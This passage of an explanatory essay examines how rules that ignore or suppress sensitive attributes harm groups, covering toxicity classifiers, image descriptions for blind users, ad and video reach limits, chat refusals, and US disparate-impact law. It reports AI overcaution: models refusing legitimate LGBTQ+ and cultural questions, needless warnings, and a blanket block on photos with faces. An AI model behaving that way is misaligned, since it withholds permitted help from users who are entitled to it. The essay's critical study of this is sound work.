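The cause was the examples used to train the methods to recognize toxicity. People who label such examples often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the names of these groups appear in it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comments that contain the word "Muslim", 400 of them abusive, and 9,000 that don't, 900 of them abusive. A classifier that used only this word would give a recipe request from a user who mentions being Muslim a 40% chance of being abusive, compared with 10% for the same request without the word. A real classifier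 uses other words too, but the group's name still raises the score.

Xu and colleagues mention a Microsoft chatbot, Zo, that would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Developers now rely mostly on training with rated answers. The mistake could recur if the raters treat a group's name as a warning sign, but we can't infer how often it does from figures for GPT-2.

### Describing people in photographs

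Blind people often use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud along with any written descriptions of its images. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. An image description might leave out what these users wanted to know about other people, or describe the users themselves wrongly to someone else.

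Most participants wanted more information about people's appearance. Nineteen said it was particularly important when the conversation was about race, gender or disability. One Indian woman learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague mentioned it while talking about unequal pay. If she had known, she might have raised such subjects with the colleague earlier. But several participants worried that describing race or gender in every image would overemphasize them, since a sighted person might notice something else first.

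Bennett's participants disagreed about whether AI should provide these descriptions. Six wanted companies to release the feature despite the risk of errors, nine wanted them to deal with the problems first, and ten doubted that AI was suitable at all. Bennett had recruited them through activist groups, so they may have known more about AI bias than most blind people. The risk also varied by attribute. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that other people's wrong descriptions had hurt them significantly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour.

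The participants agreed more about wording. If the describer doesn't know how someone identifies, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details, such as skin tone or hairstyle, to a guess about race or gender. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line between sorting people by eye colour and deducing their race. Visible details are less useful to some users, though. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" would mean to someone who had never seen colour.

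In March 2023, Be My Eyes, a company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began trials of Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision to describe photographs. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that the app later stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand. Mosen felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. OpenAI worried that the model would recognise people, which could break laws on biometric data in Illinois and Europe, and that it might make inappropriate comments about someone's gender or emotions.

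In September the app went from blurring faces to rejecting any photograph that contained one, according to David Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland. Users lost the description of the whole scene, including the clothes and the landscape. Some had been hearing descriptions of their own children for the first time, and the loss caused an uproar. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) acknowledged that, without facial descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. The descriptions came back about a day after that statement.

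A week after the statement, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) said the company had trained the model to refuse most requests about sensitive traits because errors and stereotypes might affect some groups more than others. OpenAI was designing an exception that would let Be My Eyes describe people's faces and features without naming them. Blind users were worse off while the block lasted, and its quick removal suggests that a narrower rule was feasible. But the block may have benefited some of the people in the photographs.

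By 2025 Be My AI was describing gender, age and ethnicity. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a blind user says she enjoyed learning that her friend was East Asian. Eight of the nine users who discussed descriptions of people had problems with their accuracy or tact. The app mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. It also called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and one user suggested that it should just mention the hair. That would let the app avoid a bad guess without staying silent, and it is close to what Bennett and colleagues' participants had asked for.

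Blind people also use AI to learn what they themselves look like, and they can't easily check the answer. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports psychologists' concern that AI judgements of beauty could contribute to anxiety and depression. That concern is a reason to limit judgements about attractiveness, but a weak reason to withhold someone's hair colour.

### Limits on who sees a post or advertisement

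In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had limited the audience of users it considered vulnerable to bullying. TikTok's moderators looked for signs of conditions such as autism, Down syndrome or a facial disfigurement, and restricted some of these users' videos to the country where they had posted them. For users TikTok thought especially vulnerable, the app stopped recommending a video once it reached several thousand views. The affected users included disabled people, fat people and people who described themselves as gay or displayed a rainbow flag.

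TikTok replied that it had adopted the policy as a blunt, temporary response to bullying, and accepted that the approach had been wrong. The policy was very different from attribute-blindness, because moderators had to identify disabled people to hide them. It was a silence rule only in its effect on the audience, which saw less of these users and didn't know why. The harm is clearer than with training data, since a smaller audience is a loss to someone who posts videos to reach people. The policy also wasn't necessary to protect these users, because TikTok could have let them choose a smaller audience or acted against the bullies.

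Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted a rule with a better justification. From January 2022 it stopped advertisers from selecting people by their apparent interest in topics related to health, sexual orientation, religion or politics, such as chemotherapy, same-sex marriage or Jewish holidays. Meta said experts had warned that advertisers could use such categories to harm people in under-represented groups. It also acknowledged that charities and small businesses would find it harder to reach people.

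Suppose a clinic can afford to show an advertisement for HIV prevention drugs 10,000 times. It would reach 2,000 people who could benefit from the drugs if they make up one in five of a targeted audience, but only 200 if they make up one in 50 of the general local audience. The real loss may be smaller, because Meta still let advertisers select people by age and location or use lists of their existing supporters, and its software learns who responds to an advertisement. Harm to health campaigns is therefore plausible, but proving it would require comparing how many people they reached, or how many came for treatment, before and after the change. For the change to do more harm than good, the lost reach would also have to outweigh the benefit to people whom a hostile advertiser could no longer single out.

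### Refusals in chat

A chat assistant removes a subject most directly by refusing to discuss it. A refusal could leave a gay teenager without advice about safer sex, or an employee without an explanation of discrimination law. Recent studies show that models sometimes refuse to discuss such subjects, but they do not show that models generally refuse people who disclose a minority identity.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on survey questions about cultural attitudes, 29 of them on sensitive subjects. Questions about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate, at 42%. When the models answered these questions, they were reasonably accurate, so the refusals withheld information they could have provided. Questions about gender equality had a lower refusal rate (22%), but the answers were often wrong, so reducing refusals there would mostly give users more bad answers.

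The models' safety training seems partly responsible. Some models without it also often failed to answer the sensitive questions, but they had similar trouble with less sensitive ones. The format also mattered, since almost every model trained to follow instructions refused to rate how justifiable something was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether the subject was terrorism or homosexuality. Because there were so few questions on each subject, the 42% figure may reflect their format as much as their content.

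*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) supports this explanation. It asked models how society views various groups, and their refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group. Many refusals included an apology and a statement that the model couldn't generalise about people by gender or sexual orientation. But the prompts asked about other people's prejudices, which a researcher or teacher might have good reason to discuss.

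Mental health questions gave a more encouraging result. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior* (2026) put 50 questions to a model in three versions, from a user who disclosed no sexual orientation, a straight user and an LGBTQIA+ user. It asked each version three times, and none of the 450 answers was a refusal. This rules out frequent refusals on these questions but not rare ones. If the model refused LGBTQIA+ users 1% of the time, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing no refusals in the 150 answers to them.

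In the most striking error in that study, a woman had disclosed only her gender, but the model replied as if she had said she was bisexual and treated her whole problem as one of sexual identity. A study that counted only refusals would have missed this error because the model did answer her.

Refusal counts also depend on what is classed as a refusal. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an answer with an ethical warning as a partial refusal. A user who gets the information with an unnecessary warning has lost much less than one who gets nothing. The study also looked at requests for harmful content about different groups, where a refusal protects the group. A developer could therefore equalize refusal rates across groups by refusing more abusive requests or by refusing more legitimate questions, with very different effects on the people concerned.

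These studies document a loss of information in some settings, but none followed users to see whether they found it elsewhere. Resulting harm to health or legal rights is plausible but was not measured.

### What the developers' rules say

The leading developers' published rules don't ban mention of sensitive attributes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the February 2025 version as a commitment to let people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping safeguards against real harm.

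*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the main rules in that version of the spec. Under one, the assistant should avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, which is much narrower than avoiding all discussion of those groups. Another restricts sensitive personal data but allows the assistant to transform material the user supplies. A patient could therefore ask for a translation of a letter about their own HIV treatment, although a simple filter for health data might block the request.

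Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It says that unhelpful answers are never automatically safe, and criticises refusals based on unlikely harms as well as needless warnings and lectures. It also tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users based on protected characteristics, even if the business instructs it to. This rule concerns how an attribute is used, and Claude may need to notice the attribute to follow it.

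Both approaches leave room for mistakes. A model can misjudge whether a remark about a group is hateful, or whether a harm is too unlikely to justify a refusal. Companies that build products on these models can also add their own filters. A clinic could choose a model that discusses sexual health freely and still block every message that contains the word "sex".

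## How US law treats neutral rules that harm a group

A company can break US discrimination law even if its software ignores race and it intends no harm. Disparate-impact liability covers neutral practices that harm a group, so it can apply to some of the harms caused by rules against using sensitive attributes. Federal agencies have been abandoning it since April 2025. They can remove it from their own regulations but not from statutes, and individuals can still sue under those statutes.

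### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Civil Rights Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Court held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for a group, and that an employer must show such requirements relate to job performance.

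The lower courts' finding about intent was doubtful, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the way the government has applied *Griggs*, uses these facts to argue that the case was really about disguised intent. But the Court didn't rest its decision on those facts. It said Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at employers' motives.

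In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests. If an employer using a test selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. The employer must then validate the test by showing that scores predict job performance, that the test is a representative sample of the work (such as a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job requires.

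*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made these cases harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most people in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance proved nothing by itself, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, many employers' only practical defence would be to hire by racial quota. The Court also decided that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to prove it inadequate.

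Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires employers to prove their justification. Plaintiffs must still identify a specific practice, unless the parts of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis. The Act also wrote disparate-impact liability into the text of Title VII. Until then, that liability had depended on the Court's reading of the law.

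### A hiring algorithm in three steps

Suppose a company uses software to decide whom to interview for jobs at its call centre. The software has no data on race. It scores applicants on their experience, a short test and the distance from their home to the office, because past employees who lived further away tended to leave sooner. It picks 400 of the 1,000 white applicants (40%) and 120 of the 500 Black applicants (24%), so the rate for Black applicants is 60% of the rate for white applicants.

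Rejected applicants who sue must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Their expert reruns the software without distance, still choosing 520 people, and it picks 360 white and 160 Black applicants. The gap falls from 16 percentage points to 4, so using distance causes most of it. To find this out, the expert needs access to the software and a record of applicants' race. If the software had combined hundreds of inputs whose effects nobody could separate, the applicants might have had to use the exception in the 1991 Act and challenge the score as a whole.

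The company must then prove that its use of distance is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". According to its records, 30% of recruits who lived more than ten miles away left within six months, compared with 20% of the others. If replacing someone costs $4,000, a distant recruit costs the company an extra $400 on average. Title VII doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", so the result may depend on the judge. A lenient judge might accept any real saving, while a strict one might object that seven out of ten distant recruits stayed at least six months.

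Even if the company proves its case, the applicants can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. The applicants propose that the company stop using distance and instead ask people whether they can reliably get to the office for an early shift. In the company's records, the answers predict who will leave as accurately as distance does. Asking the question costs almost nothing and would lead to interviews for 365 white applicants and 155 Black applicants. If the company refuses to replace distance with this question, it should lose the case.

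The applicants never had to show that anyone at the company thought about race. Removing race from a score prevents the most obvious kind of disparate treatment, but the company must still justify the remaining inputs if they exclude a protected group. A race-blind algorithm is not illegal merely because its results are unequal. If distance had been essential and had no substitute, the company would have won despite the same 16-point gap.

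The test works only where another neutral rule would do less harm. If a score is wrong for a group because it omits the attribute that defines the group, as the diabetes calculator is for Asian patients, the obvious correction is to add that attribute. But an employer that scored applicants by race would be committing disparate treatment, so a court could hardly order this as an alternative.

The tax audits described earlier fit the test much better, although Title VII doesn't apply to them. The racial gap among people who claimed the credit depended mainly on what the IRS chose to look for, and a different target would have reversed the gap. In a similar case against an employer, a court would have to decide whether an alternative that costs more but earns the money back is "equally effective".

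### The safeguards in *Inclusive Communities*

In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The case concerned where Texas directed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court also limited these claims. Under its "robust causality requirement", a plaintiff cannot rely on a statistical gap alone and must show that the defendant's policy caused it. Defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interest their policy serves, and the law should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

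The Court gave a constitutional reason for these limits. If landlords, developers or city councils could lose a case because of a statistical disparity alone, they might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves, and a law that led them to do so might violate equal protection. The government now relies heavily on this warning to argue against the way agencies have used the doctrine in employment.

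### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible. A Justice Department press release quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. This overstates the law, because a gap creates no presumption until a plaintiff traces it to a particular practice. Even then, the call-centre company could defend its use of distance. The objection is stronger for a small employer that can't afford the studies it would need to win.

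Agencies could remove protections against unintended discrimination fastest where those protections existed only in their own regulations. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution itself forbids only intentional discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes that receive federal money, does not mention unintended effects, but agency rules under it covered them for decades. The Justice Department removed its version of these rules in December 2025. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it would do the same, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed on 23 July, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that it will now treat a harmful school policy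 as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

Private lawsuits can't easily replace federal enforcement, because the Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce the Title VI rules on disparate impact. If a school district chose pupils for advanced classes with a race-blind algorithm that excluded most of the Black pupils, a federal agency could once have demanded a justification. The parents would now have to prove under Title VI that the district meant to exclude their children.

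In credit, too, the explicit test for discriminatory effects was in a regulation, Regulation B. The April 2026 rule that removed it took effect on 21 July. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over the change on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such lawsuit. The plaintiffs also object to new limits on special credit programmes and to a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The old ban had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping their branches and marketing out of Black neighbourhoods.

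Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, says that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in "new and disguised ways" in products that use AI. The centre adds that the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. The gap is good evidence of continuing inequality, but it persisted through five decades of Regulation B, so we can infer little from it about how much the lost test was achieving. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, but it doesn't cover people refused a car loan by a blind algorithm.

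In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate-impact cases. The agency argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC can't remove disparate-impact liability from Title VII, but it has been withdrawing its own guidance on how to comply. On 30 June it withdrew two documents on voluntary affirmative action, both nearly 40 years old. On 28 October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records. In that guidance, the EEOC had warned employers that rejecting every applicant with a record could be unlawful, because arrests and convictions are more common in some racial groups. It had urged them to consider the offence, the job and how long ago the crime took place. The rescission took effect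 immediately, but it doesn't require employers to abandon lawful practices they adopted in response to the guidance.

Some employers may now reject more people with convictions. The effect on Black applicants as a whole is harder to predict, because the old guidance may have led some employers to guess at applicants' records from their race, as in Agan and Starr's experiment, though it let employers ask about records.

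On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff by type of job. The commission took public comments on the plan until 24 August. The opinion article *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) criticises the vote. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have settled a case like the call centre one, but they help officials spot which employers to investigate. The 1978 guidelines are also close to withdrawal. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal to withdraw them had gone to the White House for review.

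### The Justice Department's argument

The legal basis for much of this is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026. The office, which advises the rest of the executive branch, wrote it after the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked whether the commission's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The office concluded that the approach was unconstitutional. It reinterpreted the disparate-impact part of Title VII as a means of detecting hidden intent, rather than declaring that part unconstitutional. On this reading, a neutral practice is unlawful only if the evidence suggests a significant likelihood of deliberate discrimination.

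The office's argument is mainly about incentives. Title VII protects white people and men as well as minorities and women, and nearly every job requirement disadvantages one group or another. An employer that doubts it could justify a requirement in court may decide that it is safest to equalize results across groups. It could do this by choosing people by race or by choosing tests for their racial results, as New Haven did when it threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better (the dispute in *Ricci v. DeStefano*). The office argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so.

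The office makes the same complaint about the 1978 guidelines. To validate a test, an employer must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study, and one popular manual on validation is 192 pages long. An employer also has to compare results by race to learn whether it needs a study. The office concludes that the guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice. But an employer can compare results by race without revealing applicants' race to the people and software that choose among them. The comparison becomes racial decision-making only if the employer acts on it for racial reasons.

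The opinion sets three limits on disparate-impact claims and treats each as essential. The first makes business necessity easy to prove. The call-centre company would only need to show that using distance is rational or helpful, and a saving of $400 per recruit would surely be enough. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements count as job-related unless a plaintiff shows otherwise. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of graduation requirement in *Griggs*. Duke Power, the employer in that case, would now start with a presumption in its favour, and the workers' best hope would be the evidence of segregation.

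The second limit is that plaintiffs must address causation as soon as they file a claim. The rejected applicants would have to name the practice and give plausible facts showing that it causes the gap. They may not yet know that the software uses distance, because courts generally don't make a defendant hand over its records until a claim has survived its first challenge. This requirement would be harder to meet when a company discloses little about its algorithm.

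Under the third limit, the plaintiff's alternative must work as well as the company's rule and cost no more. The company would win if the two sides' experts could reasonably disagree about whether the question on early shifts predicts resignations as accurately as distance does. The office reasons that an employer that rejects a less effective or more expensive alternative probably does so because of those drawbacks, whereas rejecting an alternative with no drawbacks suggests that the employer wants the unequal result.

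These limits would protect most blind algorithms. A model that learned from old records to score people lower for living far away has no motive, and the managers who bought it may not have known how it would affect Black applicants. As the opinion reads the law, they would be at risk mainly if they rejected an equally good alternative that someone had shown them.

Even that rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. The office also maintains that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, the call-centre company discriminates against white applicants if it replaces distance with the new question because more Black applicants would then get interviews, but refusing to do so gives a court reason to infer that it is discriminating against Black applicants. The company would be safe only if it could find another reason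 to make the change.

### The replies

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Husch Blackwell, sets out their arguments. They argue that Title VII was never concerned only with motives, because it has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They add that the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on both disparate treatment and disparate impact for decades. They also say the Justice Department relies too much on a *Ricci* opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about electoral districts.

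The former officials have the stronger argument about the text, because the 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and necessary. Presuming that most practices are job-related comes close to restoring the part of *Wards Cove* that Congress overrode.

They also object that the Justice Department offers no evidence that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into deciding by race. *Ricci* is evidence that this can happen, but a case about one fire department is little evidence of how often it does. Employers also have a legal reason not to decide by race, since one that raised Black applicants' scores to avoid a disparate-impact suit would expose itself to a disparate-treatment suit. But choosing between neutral tests partly for their racial results is harder to detect, and the pressure to do that is probably stronger.

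The former officials call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring. They warn that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without checking whether the results relate to the job. Their worry seems justified, because a rule that requires proof of intent gives an employer little reason to find out what its software does. Under the older approach, an employer that didn't check its software risked having a plaintiff's expert check it.

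### What remains enforceable

An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies, but it can't amend Title VII or bind a court. The law firm Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established test because rejected applicants can still sue under the statute and existing precedents. The opinion also doesn't address claims about age, which the Supreme Court allowed under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Older applicants could still challenge hiring software that isn't given dates of birth but scores people lower for having graduated long ago.

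Private lawsuits are a limited safeguard because someone rejected by software rarely knows how other applicants fared, and may need a lawyer and a statistician to find out. The EEOC could investigate without a paying client and demand an employer's records. Without that help, plaintiffs will probably bring fewer cases, mainly against large employers.

States can enforce their own laws, some of which mirror Title VII or go further. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. New Jersey has had detailed rules on disparate impact since late 2025. Lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association call them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact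 regime in the nation", according to Lee (2026) in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes its argument that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The association is using the Justice Department's argument about incentives against a state. A court ruling that accepted this argument could threaten similar laws elsewhere, which an opinion addressed to the EEOC can't do.

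The Supreme Court may soon change the law. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that a group of parents accuses the district of designing a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. A court had dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not under-represented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intent.

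Suppose Asian Americans made up 40% of applicants, and a new policy cut their share of places from 60% to 45%. Because 45% is still more than 40%, they could not sue under the reasoning that ended the case, even if officials had meant to reduce their numbers. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could also affect employment law. If the parents win, white applicants might make a similar claim against the call-centre company for dropping distance from its software to narrow the racial gap, even though they would still get interviews at a higher rate than Black applicants (36.5% compared with 31%).

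## When the law allows an attribute to be considered as a remedy

When a rule harms a group because it ignores a sensitive attribute, the less harmful alternative may be a rule that uses the attribute, but using it may be unlawful disparate treatment. For example, the sex-blind model of the invented lender in the section on credit gives the same 9% risk score to 200 women with a 5% risk of default and 800 men with a 10% risk, because they all have three years of work experience. The lender's limit is 8%, so it refuses everyone, including 190 women who would have repaid.

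If women have shorter careers on average, they could argue that the model rejects them disproportionately and without good reason. Regulation B supported that argument until July 2026. They would now have to persuade a court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers unintended effects, or rely on state law. They would also have to propose an alternative, and the obvious one is a model that uses sex.

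With that model, the lender would approve the 200 women and refuse the 800 men. A man whose application matched an approved woman's could then complain that the lender refused him only because of his sex. He would be no worse off than under the blind model, which also refused him, but he would have a strong case because the Act forbids lenders to consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The lender therefore takes less legal risk by keeping the blind model, even though it is less accurate and worse for women.

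### Affirmative action by employers

Courts have worked out the rules on favouring a disadvantaged group mostly in employment cases. At Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, fewer than 2% of skilled craftworkers were Black, compared with about 39% of the local workforce. In 1974 the company and the steelworkers' union reserved half the places in a new training scheme for Black employees until the two percentages roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white worker, sued after Black colleagues with less seniority got places and he did not.

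The Supreme Court upheld the plan in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), holding that Title VII lets private employers adopt such plans voluntarily. A plan must aim to break down old patterns of segregation, must be temporary, and must not restrict white workers unnecessarily. Kaiser had dismissed nobody to make room, and half the places remained open to white workers.

In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to sex. Santa Clara County, California, had promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 in an interview where she scored 73. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The Court accepted that imbalance as a reason to count sex as one factor among several, and did not require the county to prove that it had discriminated in the past.

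Even if these cases applied to lending, they would not fit the lender's situation well. Kaiser wanted to reach a target and then stop. The lender has no target for its share of female borrowers, and it would need to consider sex for as long as men and women with the same work experience had different risks.

Before the Civil Rights Act of 1991, government employment offices ranked people who took an aptitude test against others of their own racial group, so two people with the same number of correct answers could get different scores. The Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as a remedy. If a hiring program's output counts as such a test, an employer can't use the separate thresholds for men and women that Lipton and colleagues prefer. A program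 that uses sex as an input is harder to classify, because a man and a woman who give the same answers may get different scores even though nobody adjusts them afterwards.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of its promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, and all ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city feared a disparate-impact suit if it used the results. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that discarding them was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated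 to the job or that the city had refused an equally good and less harmful alternative.

Under this standard, an employer's freedom to correct a harm depends on its legal liability for that harm. If courts adopted the narrow view of disparate impact in the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, fewer employers could show that they were likely to lose a suit. Fewer could then justify a correction under *Ricci*, even though the harm to the excluded group would be the same.

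### Strict scrutiny after 2023

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments but not private companies. A government that classifies people by race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and action narrowly tailored to that interest. The test for classifying people by sex is somewhat easier to pass, requiring an important interest and a close connection between that interest and the classification.

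In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering applicants' race. It found that courts could not measure goals such as training future leaders, that considering race disadvantaged some applicants because places were limited, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end point. The universities could still consider what an applicant wrote about how race had affected their life, if it showed something about their character or abilities.

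*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made it easier for members of majority groups to sue employers. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The lower courts had required her to produce extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms. The Court did not decide whether an employer may consider sex or race as a remedy, so *Weber* and *Johnson* remain binding on lower courts.

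The most recent major ruling concerns electoral districts, where Louisiana faced a difficulty similar to the lender's. In 2022 the state adopted a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids practices that give voters of one race less opportunity to elect their chosen representatives. The state drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters then sued because it had used race to do so. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against the state, calling its attempt to satisfy the federal judge "understandable" but unconstitutional.

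The majority accepted that complying with Section 2 can be a compelling interest but narrowed what Section 2 requires. A state now violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The evidence about Louisiana's first map did not meet that standard, so the state had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing the second.

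The ruling also restates when a government may use race as a remedy. The government must identify specific past discrimination that broke the law, since discrimination in society at large is not enough. It must also determine the extent of the injury and have strong evidence that a race-based remedy is necessary. The policy that gave Black kidney patients their waiting time back would fit parts of this test unusually well, because hospitals could calculate how much time each patient had lost. But its defenders might still have to show that using the old equation was illegal.

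Justice Kagan's dissent imagines a circular district that is 90% Black, surrounded by five districts that are 90% white. Black residents mostly vote Democratic and white residents mostly vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and adds one to each of six new districts, all with white majorities. Black voters can no longer elect the candidates they prefer. Under the majority's test, they would have to show that race and not party explained the map, which is very difficult when the two overlap so closely. Kagan argues that Congress had already rejected an intent test in 1982, when it amended Section 2 to cover a practice that "results in" unequal opportunity. She has the stronger argument about the text. The majority replies that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination in voting, so Congress could not ban unequal effects alone under its power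 to enforce that amendment.

In June the Court restored maps drawn by Alabama's legislature that a lower court had found intentionally discriminatory, and its order referred to "our colorblind Constitution". Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend ‘Colorblind Constitution’ Embrace* (2026) traces the phrase to Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case that upheld a law segregating Black people. Nikolas Bowie of Harvard Law School told the outlet that the Court now uses Harlan's language to let discrimination against Black voters continue. Josh Blackman of South Texas College of Law sees a consistent principle that a government must disregard race even when it says it is trying to help minorities.

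### Lending programmes for disadvantaged groups

The law once let lenders openly use sex or race in special purpose credit programmes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows these programmes, which offer loans to a disadvantaged group or meet a particular social need. Under the old Regulation B, a for-profit lender had to write a plan and identify a group that it would probably refuse or charge more under its usual standards. The hypothetical lender could have used such a programme to reach the women its model underrated.

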